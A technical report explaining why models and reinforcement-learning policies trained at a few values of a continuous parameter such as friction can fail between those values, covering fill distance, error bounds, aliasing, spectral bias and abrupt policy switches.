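# Generalisation gaps between sampled values of a continuous training parameter

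## What it means to train at sampled values of a continuous parameter

Many learning systems are trained at a few values of a continuous quantity and then have to work at every value in between. For example, developers might use a simulator to train a robot to slide boxes across a floor, with friction coefficients of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. Suppose the robot does well at all three, and a customer then puts it on a floor with a coefficient of 0.4, which was never used in training. The robot may push with a force between those it learned for 0.2 and 0.6, which is probably right. But good scores at those two values don't rule out that it will push as if the floor were ice, or do something that suits neither value.

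In this report, an *environment parameter* is a continuous quantity, such as friction, viewing angle or an object's position, that stays fixed for a whole episode or image and affects what the right output is or how hard it is to find. Researchers mostly call it "context". The *training grid* is the finite set of parameter values used in training, whether or not they are evenly spaced. Values in that set are *on-grid*, and other values within the trained range are *off-grid*.

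How coarse a grid is can be put in one number, the *fill distance*: the greatest distance from any value in the range to its nearest training value. Climaco and Garcke (2023), in *On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression*, define it for a pool X of candidate points and a chosen training subset L as

h = max over x in X of ( min over x′ in L of ‖x − x′‖ )

and the formula works equally well when X is an interval. For the robot, h is 0.2, and the customer's floor sits exactly where the distance is greatest.

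The fill distance depends on the scale used to measure it, so it means little until someone has said which scale matters for the task. Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to swing up a simulated pendulum at lengths of 0.07, 0.16, 0.34, 0.73 and 1.58. On a linear scale, the fill distance is 0.425, which is half the gap between the two longest lengths. On a logarithmic scale, the lengths are almost evenly spaced, since each is a little over twice the one before.

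### How training grids arise

Some grids are simulator presets. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) introduces CARL, a library of standard control tasks with adjustable physics. Of its 145 adjustable features, 91% are continuous, yet one illustration shows ground friction as three surfaces (grass, concrete and ice). Other grids come from the source of the training data. When a network is trained to replace a lookup table, as in aircraft collision avoidance, the training data has correct answers only at the table's entries. Similarly, a camera rig photographs an object only from its cameras' positions. Developers choose other grids themselves, as a short list of settings such as a few token budgets for a language model's reasoning.

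Many of these choices reflect limits on time, equipment and computation. Climaco and Garcke consider problems where each label requires a numerical simulation or a laboratory experiment. In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) point out that a new training environment may mean designing and building another robot. Even in simulation, training a separate policy for every value multiplies the computation required. In *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Li and colleagues (2024) train at a few well-chosen values and reuse the resulting policies at others, because training a policy takes a lot of computation and testing a trained one takes little.

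Developers also leave gaps in the training range on purpose. *Non-Prehensile Aerial Manipulation using Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a flying robot that moves an object over a table without grasping it. The robot was trained at friction values from 0.05 to 0.3 and from 0.55 to 0.8, then tested from 0.2 to 0.6, the usual range for objects on wood. More than half of the test range fell in the gap. The reasoning was that the extremes are hardest, so a policy that copes with them should cope with the middle. On average, the robot completed the task at least once in each test environment at every friction value. This is encouraging, but the standard is low, and a robot could meet it while doing noticeably worse at 0.45 than at 0.25.

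*Domain randomisation* draws environment parameters at random during training so that the policy works across a range of values. It can still leave gaps between the sampled values. If the developer draws 64 values once and trains on those, they form a training grid with irregular spacing. Drawing new values in every episode makes the gaps small, provided there are enough episodes and not too many parameters.

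### The contextual Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward for each step, and a distribution over starting states. A *contextual* Markov decision process is a family of these, one for each value c of the environment parameter. Changing c may change the physics, the reward, the starting states or what the agent can observe. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, require that c change only between episodes. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, apply the framework to agents that learn a predictive model of their surroundings.

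A *policy*, written π, is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Its *return* is the total reward it collects in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. Chapman and colleagues write the expected return of π at parameter value c as

J(π, c) = E[ Σ γᵗ Rₜ ]

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. For an image classifier, accuracy at c can take the place of J.

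A *parameter-conditioned policy* receives c as an input, while a *parameter-blind policy* must act on its other observations alone. Benjamins and colleagues describe a three-state task in which one action earns a reward of 10 under one setting and 1 under another. The agent sees the same state under both settings, so no fixed response to that state can be best for both. They also prove that a policy that is optimal for every value of c is guaranteed to exist only among policies that receive c. A blind policy can still do well if its observations reveal the parameter. For example, a robot with a memory can measure how quickly a box slows down and adjust its next push.

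Without such clues, a policy tends to learn a compromise. The experiments in *Implicit Physics-aware Policy for Dynamic Manipulation of Rigid Objects* (2025) fixed friction at 0.25, 0.45 and 0.65. A version of the policy without system identification, the step that estimates hidden physical properties, overshot its target at 0.25 and undershot it at 0.65. *Preparing for the Unknown* (2017) tested a simulated hopping robot on a track where friction was 0.9 except for one ten-metre stretch. The policy did worse when its friction input stayed at 0.9 than when it received the true value.

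Supplying too low a value can have different effects from supplying too high a value. *Friction-Aware Safety Locomotion for Wheeled-legged Robots using Vision Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that held the friction input constant while the real friction varied between 0.5 and 1.5. When the input was too low, the robot moved cautiously and stayed stable but followed its commands less exactly. When it was too high, the robot moved aggressively and was more likely to slip. If the box-pushing robot could select only from its three presets, rounding 0.4 down to 0.2 would presumably have different effects from rounding it up to 0.6.

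Supplying the exact value avoids the rounding, but a conditioned network trained at 0.2 and 0.6 and not at 0.4 has still never received 0.4 as an input. Its output at 0.4 depends on how it happened to connect its behaviour at the other two values.

### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure of generalisation is the difference between two average returns. Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as a policy's mean return over the training values minus its mean return over the test values. Cho and colleagues use the absolute difference in return between the one value at which they train a policy and the value at which they apply it. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses of the gap. A policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero, and if the test values are easier or harder than the training values, the gap combines that difference in difficulty with any failure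 to generalise.

A task's difficulty normally varies with the value of a physical parameter. In one task, Ndir and colleagues trained policies to drive a car out of a valley at engine powers of −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, and their test values included 0. No policy can get a car with no engine power up the hill, so a low score at 0 is not evidence that the training values were poorly chosen.

What the comparison needs is a reference for how well an agent could do at each value. Benjamins and colleagues propose the "optimality gap", the optimal return minus the actual return, averaged over parameter values. Where nobody knows the optimum, they train a separate specialist at each value and use its return. Following them, let J∗(c) be the return at c of a reference policy trained at c. The *shortfall* of π at c is

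shortfall(c) = J∗(c) − J(π, c)

and the *between-sample gap* is

gap = mean shortfall off-grid − mean shortfall on-grid.

For safety questions, the worst off-grid shortfall can replace the off-grid mean. Chapman and colleagues use a related worst-case standard, under which a policy is (U, ε)-optimal if no competing policy beats it by more than ε at any value in the set U.

Invented numbers for the box-pushing robot show how far the raw scores can mislead:

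| Friction | On the grid? | Reference J∗(c) | Robot J(π, c) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | yes | 70 | 65 | 5 |
| 0.4 | no | 90 | 75 | 15 |
| 0.6 | yes | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| 0.8 | no | 96 | 85 | 11 |
| 1.0 | yes | 90 | 85 | 5 |

The robot's average return is 80 both on and off the grid, so the raw gap is zero. But slippery floors are hard for any policy, and the low score at 0.2 reduces the on-grid average. Measured against the references, the mean shortfall is 5 on-grid and 13 off-grid. The between-sample gap is therefore 8, or 10 if the worst off-grid shortfall is used instead of the mean.

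The formula has a flaw too, because a useless policy that earned 10 on every floor would also have a gap of 8, with a mean shortfall of 75 on-grid and 83 off-grid. The gap is therefore of little use without the on-grid shortfall. Rescaling the returns helps. Ndir and colleagues set the return of a random agent to 0 and that of a reference agent to 1 at each parameter value, so that a random policy scores the same at every value. Their reference agent trained only at the task's default value, so 1 is not the maximum score, and some of their averages exceed it. Mesbah and Wu instead take the logarithm of the ratio of the prediction error at a new value to the error at the training value, so a result of 1 means the error is ten times as large at the new value.

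A specialist is an imperfect reference. Benjamins and colleagues note that it may not reach the best possible return, and that the estimate also depends on how many parameter values have a specialist. Cho and colleagues found, on a traffic benchmark, that choosing the best transferred policy for each variant could beat training a new policy on that variant. The shortfall is then negative, and the sensible reference is the best available policy for that value, whichever value it was trained at.

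### Interpolation, extrapolation and new combinations

*Interpolation* is performance at untrained values inside the trained range, and *extrapolation* is performance outside it. With one parameter, the two are easy to distinguish. In Ndir and colleagues' pendulum experiment, their proposed method averaged 1.01 on the rescaled score at untrained lengths inside the range and −0.03 at lengths outside it, which is no better than random. A single average over all test lengths would have hidden both results. They scored only untrained lengths this way, so the 1.01 shows good interpolation but can't be compared with a score at trained lengths.

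Two parameters allow a further case. Kirk and colleagues imagine a policy that trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. On a chart of friction against gravity the training values form an L-shape. They sort the test values as follows:

- Friction 0.5 with gravity 1 lies on the L-shape, and they call it full interpolation.
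- Friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 is *combinatorial interpolation*: the policy has met each value, but never the two together.
- Friction 0.2 with gravity 0.5, or friction 1.1 with gravity 1.5, is extrapolation, because at least one value lies outside its trained range.

The survey also describes the combinatorial region as the convex hull of the training set, the smallest region without dents that contains it. That description does not fit the example, because the hull of this L-shape is a triangle, and friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 falls outside it. The rectangle spanned by the two separate ranges does fit the example.

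"Full interpolation" in this scheme covers any value in the trained range, whether or not training used that exact value. Studying between-sample gaps requires distinguishing these two cases, and the survey allows for this. The number of training values sets the density of a training set whose shape is already fixed, and a test can also use values between two separate trained ranges. Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered quantity such as friction to be the easiest form of generalisation and extrapolation to be harder. An agent that handles each parameter separately can still fail on new combinations. Benjamins and colleagues varied pole length and control interval in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and found no reliable combinatorial interpolation, whether or not the agent received the parameters as inputs.

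### Grid gaps and ordinary error

A policy can also perform poorly at the values it trained on, which gaps between grid values can't explain. Benjamins and colleagues trained one parameter-blind CartPole agent on 64 pole lengths and tested it on the same 64. It scored at least 30 points below the specialists on average and finished around 40% fewer episodes. The agent may have lacked the information, capacity or training time to perform well at all 64 lengths, and a finer grid would not provide any of these.

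Subtracting the on-grid shortfall removes this kind of error only if the error is equally large at all values, which it may not be. In the invented table, a friction of 0.4 might be hard for any policy that also has to handle 0.2 and 1.0. Adding 0.4 to the grid and training again with the same total number of episodes would test this. If the shortfall at 0.4 drops from 15 to about 5, the missing training value was the cause. If it stays near 15, the robot has an ordinary weakness that happens to lie between two grid points. Each grid needs more than one training run, because two runs of the same reinforcement-learning algorithm can produce quite different policies. Ndir and colleagues trained ten times and tested each agent for 20 episodes at every value.

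## Why a network that is right at the samples can be wrong between them

If the box-pushing robot's other observations are held fixed, the force of its push depends only on the friction coefficient, c. The correct force is f(c), and the network's force is g(c). Training compares the two only at c = 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and infinitely many functions match f at those three values. The difference between f and g at c = 0.4 depends on how f behaves between the samples and on which of these functions training happened to produce.

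### A bound from spacing and steepness

The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. For a function of one number, that is its steepest slope. Write L_f for the constant of the correct function and L_g for that of the learned one. Suppose the error is at most ε at every training value and the fill distance is h. Take any c in the range, and let c′ be the nearest training value, which is at most h away. Then

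|g(c) − f(c)| ≤ |g(c) − g(c′)| + |g(c′) − f(c′)| + |f(c′) − f(c)|

The middle term is at most ε. The outer terms are at most L_g h and L_f h, because neither function can change faster than its Lipschitz constant allows. So

|g(c) − f(c)| ≤ ε + (L_f + L_g) h

Climaco and Garcke prove a version of the bound for noisy labels, with an extra term for the size of the noise. They tested it by training a linear model on 10, 30 or 50 of 1,000 points in a square, where the correct output was the product of the two coordinates. The bound followed the general trend of the true maximum error, but it did not reflect how the error soon levelled off when the training points were well spread. The bound also limits only the maximum error, and in some of their examples a smaller fill distance did not noticeably reduce the average error compared with random selection.

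A developer can choose h and measure ε, and the task determines L_f, but low training error does not limit L_g. Suppose a network is exactly right at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and we add 10 sin(4πc) to its output. The added term is zero at all five values, so the training error stays at zero, but at 0.125 the output changes by 10. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) makes the general point that when a network has far more units than data points, little can be concluded about its output between neighbouring points without some knowledge of how training selected the weights.

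The weights give an upper bound on L_g. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) uses the product of the layers' spectral norms. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. This bound can grow exponentially with depth, so it may be too high to be useful for a deep network. Network size is not a reliable guide to L_g either. In *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023), estimates of the Lipschitz constant for image classifiers peaked near the size at which a network can just fit its training set. For fully connected networks, however, *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) reports an upper bound that seems to keep rising as the networks get even wider.

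With a single parameter, a simpler check is to run the trained network at a thousand values of c and look at the slopes, which requires no correct answers. L_f is harder to estimate because that requires correct answers off the grid.

### One sine wave on several grids

Suppose the correct output is sin(2πc) for c between 0 and 1. It rises from 0 at c = 0 to 1 at c = 0.25, falls through 0 at c = 0.5 to −1 at c = 0.75, and returns to 0 at c = 1. Its steepest slope is 2π, or about 6.28.

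If the training values are 0, 0.5 and 1, every correct output is zero. A network that outputs zero everywhere fits the training data perfectly but is wrong by 1 at 0.25 and 0.75. With h = 0.25 and L_g = 0, the bound is 1.57. It can't be smaller, because a zigzag with slopes of ±2π is also zero at all three samples and reaches 1.57 halfway between them. The samples give no sign of the error, and estimating L_f from the slopes between neighbouring samples would give zero.

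If the network is trained at 0.25 and 0.75 instead, the samples are still 0.5 apart and the fill distance over the whole range is still 0.25, but the correct outputs are +1 and −1. A straight line through these points stays within about 0.21 of the sine between them, though it extrapolates badly outside them, with an error of 2 at c = 0. The largest error between samples has fallen from 1 to about 0.21 only because the grid sits differently on the wave. Someone who doesn't already know f can't choose such a grid on purpose.

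When the samples are closer together, a fit's accuracy between them no longer depends on luck. The table compares several fits, all with zero training error. A cubic spline is a chain of cubic curves that join smoothly, here with no curvature at the two ends.

| Training values | h | Learned function | Bound | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.25 | flat | 1.57 | 1.00 |
| every 0.25 from 0 | 0.125 | straight lines | 1.29 | 0.21 |
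| every 0.25 from 0 | 0.125 | cubic spline | 1.54 | 0.02 |
| every 0.125 from 0 | 0.0625 | straight lines | 0.75 | 0.07 |

The bound predicts the error poorly. It is higher for the spline than for the straight lines, although the spline's error is ten times smaller, because it covers the case where f and g move in opposite directions, and here they rise and fall together. If f is smooth, the error for straight lines is at most s²/8 times the largest second derivative of f, where s is the spacing. For a spacing of 0.25, this tighter bound is 0.31, much closer to the actual error of 0.21, and it falls by a factor of four each time the spacing halves.

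The discussion above covers only the error in the network's output. How much return is lost depends on how that error affects the task. A push that is 0.21 too weak may not reduce the return on one floor, but may leave the box short of its target on another.

### Aliasing and the sampling theorem

*Aliasing* occurs when two different functions agree at every sample. On the grid 0, 0.5, 1, sin(2πc) and the flat line at 0 are aliases. A spacing of 0.25 distinguishes these two, but not sin(2πc) and −sin(6πc), which match at all five samples and differ by as much as 1.54 between them.

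The sampling theorem of signal processing gives the sample spacing needed to prevent this. If a function contains only frequencies below B cycles per unit, evenly spaced samples less than 1/(2B) apart determine it completely. This means taking more than two samples per cycle of the fastest component. The example has one cycle per unit, so the spacing must be below 0.5. Samples exactly 0.5 apart are at this limit, which is why their position mattered so much.

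Spacing of 0.25 meets the condition comfortably, yet straight lines still miss by 0.21. The theorem is about whether the samples contain enough information for one particular reconstruction formula, and a network may do something else with them. It also assumes that the samples continue for ever in both directions and that someone knows the highest frequency in f. A correct action that switches abruptly contains arbitrarily high frequencies, so no finite spacing is enough. (Aliasing along the parameter is separate from aliasing on an image's pixel grid, which has its own effects on object recognition.)

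Drawing the training values at random makes an exact coincidence like the three zeros unlikely, but it leaves wider gaps. Hanin notes that the largest gap among m random points shrinks like log(m)/m, compared with 1/m for evenly spaced points, and the error guarantee worsens accordingly. *Data Uniformity Improves Training Efficiency and More* (2025) reaches the compatible result that a smaller set of evenly spread points can achieve the same approximation error as a larger, less even one. The paper's theorem is about how well some network can approximate f, and training may not find that network.

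Slopes can distinguish aliases that have the same values at the samples. The sine is zero at 0, 0.5 and 1, but its slopes there are 2π, −2π and 2π. A curve that matches both the values and the slopes stays within about 0.21 of the sine, as close as straight lines through five samples. Chapman and colleagues use slopes in reinforcement learning, assuming that the physics and reward change smoothly with c and that the agent can obtain their derivatives. They prove that when the agent trains at a single value, the error in its estimate of long-run reward grows with the square of the distance from that value. They checked this in a small grid world where c was the chance of slipping, and a plot of error against distance on logarithmic scales had a slope of about 2. They didn't test values between two training points.

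### Runge's phenomenon

Reducing h doesn't help if L_g rises faster than h falls. The classic example is a polynomial fitted through evenly spaced samples. Exactly one polynomial of degree below n passes through n samples. For the smooth bump 1/(1 + 25x²) on the range −1 to 1, the polynomial through five evenly spaced samples is off by at most about 0.44. With eleven, the largest error grows to about 1.92 because the polynomial swings wildly near the ends of the range, an effect called Runge's phenomenon.

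*An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) points out that, more generally, polynomials through more and more samples don't converge to every continuous function, even with one input. For the bump, crowding the samples towards the ends fixes the problem. With samples at Chebyshev nodes, which are crowded in this way, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of samples for any function smooth enough to have a convergent power series around each point. The error on the bump therefore comes from combining a polynomial with an even grid, and a developer who added more evenly spaced samples would make it worse.

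### What trained networks do between samples

Neural networks behave differently from polynomials between samples. The most common kind uses ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Rahaman and colleagues point out that such a network always computes a continuous function made of flat pieces, and that every function of this kind has a ReLU network that computes it. With one input, the graph is a chain of straight segments. The corners can fall anywhere, so the ReLU form by itself does not prevent a spike between two samples.

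Hanin worked out which chains remain when the network has one hidden layer plus a linear term, fits the data exactly, and has the smallest weights (in total squared size) that allow it to do so. This is roughly what a very weak penalty on large weights aims for. Join the samples with straight lines and note whether the slope rises or falls at each one:

- If it rises at one end of an interval and falls at the other, or doesn't change at one end, the network follows the straight line.
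- If it rises at both ends, the network may sag below the line.
- If it falls at both ends, the network may bulge above it.

Joining neighbouring samples with straight lines gives a function g that is no steeper than the steepest of those lines, and so no steeper than f at its steepest. Its Lipschitz constant L_g is therefore at most L_f, and with samples 1/m apart the error is at most 2L_f/m. Given only L_f and the samples, no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

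For the sine with five samples, this rule gives the straight-line fit, which has an error of 0.21. For the three samples that are all zero, it gives the flat line. So a network with the smallest possible L_g can still have an error of 1, and no adjustment to the network could determine which alias was correct.

Hanin leaves open whether ordinary training arrives at these functions, and other analyses suggest that it produces smoother ones. According to *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020), a wide network with one hidden layer fits the samples while minimising a weighted total of its squared curvature. If the weighting is uniform, the result is the cubic spline from the table, which has an error of 0.02. *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2019) links training to both straight-line and cubic splines. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks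 as Splines* (2020) finds that standard starting weights produce very flat functions, and that this flatness and the scale of the weights affect how strongly training smooths the result. A tenfold difference in off-grid error can therefore come from settings that don't affect the training score. A network that starts flat and close to zero already fits the three zero samples, so training would barely change it.

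Noisy labels make errors between samples worse. If two neighbouring labels are each wrong by η in opposite directions and the samples are s apart, the line between them can be too steep by 2η/s, so closer samples produce steeper fits. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2023) shows that the smallest-weight networks can overshoot noisy data in spikes, and reports that gradient descent has produced such spikes too. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) studies how fitting every noisy label exactly ("interpolation") affects a model's ability to keep its error low when someone shifts the input slightly ("adversarial robustness"). Its simulations use 80, 150 or 300 noisy samples from curves such as x³ − x and include wide networks with the smallest weights that fit every sample. Label noise matters in reinforcement learning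 because an agent learns from returns that vary from one episode to the next.

When the labels are exact and the samples dense, trained networks can interpolate extremely well. *BWLer* (Liu, Baig and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on 100 random samples of sin(4x) between −1 and 1, nearly 80 per cycle, and tested them at 1,000 evenly spaced points. The error stalled at around 10⁻⁸. This is labelled relative error in the paper's text but mean squared error in a caption, which would make the typical error nearer 10⁻⁴. Either is negligible for a robot. Increasing the number of parameters a thousandfold reduced the error only by a factor of 10 to 100, whereas polynomials with 20 to 50 terms came close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic.

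The polynomials' advantage depends on how smooth the function is. Liu and colleagues also added a polynomial layer to networks that solve physical equations. The layer cut the error by a factor of 1,800 for a smooth wave, but increased it almost fiftyfold for Burgers' equation, whose solution is nearly discontinuous.

### Spectral bias

*Spectral bias* is the tendency of neural networks to fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. Rahaman and colleagues trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on the sum of ten sine waves, with 5, 10, 15, ..., 50 cycles between 0 and 1. They used 200 evenly spaced samples, so even the fastest wave had four per cycle, as in the sine example at a spacing of 0.25. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest had ten times the amplitude of the slowest. The spectral norms of its weights grew as it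 fitted the faster waves, which is consistent with L_g starting low and rising during training.

The usual explanation comes from very wide networks, whose training resembles a simpler method called kernel regression. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, split the training error into components and show that each shrinks roughly as exp(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, t is the number of steps and λ depends on the component. For an ordinary network, λ drops quickly as frequency rises, so high-frequency components may take impractically long to learn. According to *Spectral methods* (2026), this analysis covers only some architectures and situations. The bias towards low frequencies has been observed more widely. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning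 methods* (2025) cites cases with training methods other than gradient descent, and Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured it in image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet datasets.

When several functions fit the samples but differ between them, the bias favours the one that varies most slowly. With sine samples at a spacing of 0.25, it correctly favours the one-cycle alias over the three-cycle one, but with the three zeros it wrongly favours the flat line. In physical tasks, it is often reasonable to assume that f is the slowest function that fits.

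The length of training also matters. Rahaman and colleagues added a rapid ripple to the target values for images of handwritten digits. The error on images not used for training fell early on, before the network had fitted the ripple, and then rose. If the ripple had been part of the correct function, stopping when that error was lowest would have been a mistake, but the mistake would have shown up as error at the samples.

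A smoother function isn't always more accurate. On CIFAR-10, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that changes that improved accuracy tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies close to the examples in each class.

### How the parameter enters the network

The simplest encoding is the number itself, as when Chapman and colleagues append c to the agent's other observations. The scale of c also matters. Multiplying c by 10 before it enters the network leaves the product of steepness and fill distance unchanged, but makes the correct function vary ten times more slowly per unit of input. Spectral bias depends on that rate, so the same network will fit the function more easily, but its output can also curve more between samples.

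*Fourier features* replace c with the sines and cosines of c at several frequencies. The range of frequencies is the encoding's bandwidth. Tancik and colleagues tested different bandwidths on a signal with 256 evenly spaced points, training on every eighth point and testing on the rest. As they gave the high frequencies more weight, the training error kept falling, but the test error fell only up to a point and then rose as the network overfitted. A developer who chose the encoding with the lowest training error would therefore have chosen the one that overfitted most.

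In the sine example, suppose the model is a weighted sum of features. If sin(2πc) is one of them, five samples are enough to find its correct weight, and the fit is exact everywhere. If sin(4πc) is another, it is zero at all five samples, so its weight has no effect on the training error. Gradient descent leaves that weight at its initial value, and any resulting error appears only between the samples. With the three-sample grid, sin(2πc) is also zero at every sample, so the model can't recover the wave even with the ideal feature.

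A well-chosen bandwidth helps a great deal. Tancik and colleagues trained networks on a regular grid of a quarter of an image's pixels to give the colour at each position, then tested them on the rest. They measured peak signal-to-noise ratio, where a gain of 10 decibels means a tenth of the mean squared error. Random Fourier features raised the score from 19.3 decibels with plain coordinates to 25.6 on photographs, and from 18.4 to 30.5 on images of text. However, they had tuned the bandwidth on other images for which they had all the pixels, which someone with data only on the training grid can't do. When they let gradient descent adjust the frequencies along with the weights, the frequencies barely moved and the results didn't improve.

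A *one-hot code* gives each training value its own input, which is 1 when that value applies and 0 otherwise. For the box-pushing robot, friction of 0.2 becomes (1, 0, 0), 0.6 becomes (0, 1, 0) and 1.0 becomes (0, 0, 1). These codes are all equally far apart, so the code for 0.2 is no closer to the code for 0.6 than to the code for 1.0. Friction of 0.4 has no code. The developer could blend two codes and enter (0.5, 0.5, 0), but the network never received a blend in training. The blend is 0.71 away from either code, and it would be just as far away if the two training values were 0.39 and 0.41. Adding more friction values to the grid therefore doesn't bring the blended inputs closer to the training inputs.

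## When the right action changes between two samples

The error bound in the previous section depends on L_f, the steepest slope of the correct function. If the correct function jumps, L_f is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, however close the samples are. This can happen even when the physics is smooth, because an agent picks the best of several options, and the best option can change suddenly while the return from each changes gradually.

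*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024) gives two small examples. In one, an agent moves around a grid and earns c times its horizontal position, so it should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative. In the other, a treadmill lies between the agent and a room with a reward of 10, while a second room holds a reward of 1. An agent that is faster than the treadmill should cross it and collect the 10, and a slower agent should collect the 1. A small increase in the treadmill's speed changes the best route only if it takes the treadmill past the agent's own speed.

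Ingebrand and colleagues argue that this pattern is typical, and that the best policy mostly changes gradually with the task, with a few isolated jumps. They acknowledge that someone could contrive a task that breaks the pattern, but say they don't see this in practice. If they are right, most intervals between training values contain no jump, and poor generalisation is concentrated in the few that contain one.

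### A switch in the wrong place

Suppose an agent observes a parameter c between 0 and 1 and chooses between two routes. The safe route always pays 0.6. The risky route pays 1 if c is below 0.55 and 0 otherwise. A parameter-conditioned policy trains at 0, 0.5 and 1 and learns the best route at each value, which is risky at 0 and 0.5 and safe at 1. These results show that the best route changes somewhere between 0.5 and 1, but not where.

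If the network outputs +1 for risky and −1 for safe, and joins the samples with straight lines, it switches from risky to safe at c = 0.75. Between 0.55 and 0.75 it takes the risky route and earns nothing, when the safe route would have earned 0.6. Losing 0.6 on a fifth of the range lowers its average return by 0.12. A network that predicts the return of each route, again with straight lines between samples, would switch at 0.7, because the risky route's advantage falls from 0.4 at c = 0.5 to −0.6 at c = 1 and the line between these values crosses zero there.

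Every policy in this table is perfect at all three training values:

| Switches at | Average return | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| just above 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| 0.55 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| just below 1 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.6 |

A policy that ignored c and always took the safe route would average 0.6, so a policy that switches above about 0.92 does worse than that despite its perfect training score. (If the agent couldn't observe c, it would face a different problem, which a later section covers.)

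Adding 0.75 to the training grid moves the midpoint switch to 0.625 and cuts the average loss to 0.045. The worst loss is still 0.6, because the policy takes the risky route when the parameter is 0.6. More training values narrow the range where the policy is wrong, but they don't reduce the loss from a mistake within that range. In a safety-critical system, the size of that loss may matter more than the width of the range.

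### When a misplaced switch costs little

The loss is large here because the risky route's return drops sharply at 0.55. Suppose instead that its return falls steadily, as 1 − c, so that the two routes have equal returns at c = 0.4. A policy trained at 0, 0.5 and 1 learns to take the risky route at 0 and the safe route at 0.5 and 1. If it switches at the midpoint between 0 and 0.5, it wrongly takes the safe route between 0.25 and 0.4, but it loses at most 0.15 there, and only about 0.011 on average over the whole range.

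The best action changes as abruptly as before, but here the two options are equally good at the point where the policy should switch, so choosing the wrong one near that point loses little reward. The same is true of the example with a reward of c times position, because neither direction gives much reward when c is close to zero.

The value of crossing the treadmill could change abruptly or gradually, depending on whether rewards are discounted. With unlimited time and no discounting, an agent barely faster than the treadmill gets a reward of 10 for crossing, and one barely slower gets nothing. The crossing takes longer as the two speeds approach each other, so with discounting, the value of the 10 falls gradually towards zero. The best policy then stops using the treadmill while the agent is still slightly faster than it, at the speed where both rewards have the same discounted value.

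### The stability theorem

Chapman and colleagues prove that a policy's long-run return changes only a little when the physics and rewards change a little. Their theorem compares two environments in which the agent follows the same policy π. Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Suppose the rewards in the two environments differ by at most δ_R, and the distributions of the next state by at most δ_T. (The distance between two distributions is, roughly, how far one would have to move the probability to turn one into the other.) Then

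max |Q₁ − Q₂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × [ δ_R + γ(1 + L_π) δ_T ‖R₂‖ / (1 − γ max(1, L₂(1 + L_π))) ]

provided that

γ < 1 / ( max(L₁, L₂) (1 + L_π) )

Here L_π is the Lipschitz constant of the policy, and L₁ and L₂ are those of the two transition rules. ‖R₂‖ is the largest absolute reward in the second environment or the Lipschitz constant of its reward function, whichever is greater.

The condition on γ requires discounting to outweigh the growth of small differences at every step. If two copies of the agent start a short distance apart, their actions can differ by up to L_π times that distance. State and action together then differ by up to 1 + L_π times the distance, and the next states by up to L(1 + L_π) times.

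With L₁ = L₂ = 1, L_π = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, the condition holds and the bound is 2δ_R + 6δ_T‖R₂‖, which is quite informative. But agents often train with γ = 0.99. With L₁ and L₂ still at 1, this limits L_π to about 0.01, so the policy must hardly react to its surroundings. If the physics damps differences, so that L₁ = L₂ = 0.5, L_π can be as high as 1.02. Even then, the bound multiplies δ_T‖R₂‖ by at least 9,900, while no return can exceed 100‖R₂‖. The theorem is a good reason to expect gradual change in smooth tasks, but the bound would rarely be a useful number for a developer.

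It also excludes abrupt switches. In the theorem, π receives c as well as the state, so a policy that jumps from one route to the other at some value of c has no finite L_π.

Chapman and colleagues use a related theorem to support context sample enhancement, a training method described in a later section. Suppose a policy is within ε of optimal in an approximate model whose Q-values are within δ of the true ones. If some policy with the same limit on its Lipschitz constant is within ε of optimal in the real environment, then the first policy is within 2δ + 2ε of optimal there.

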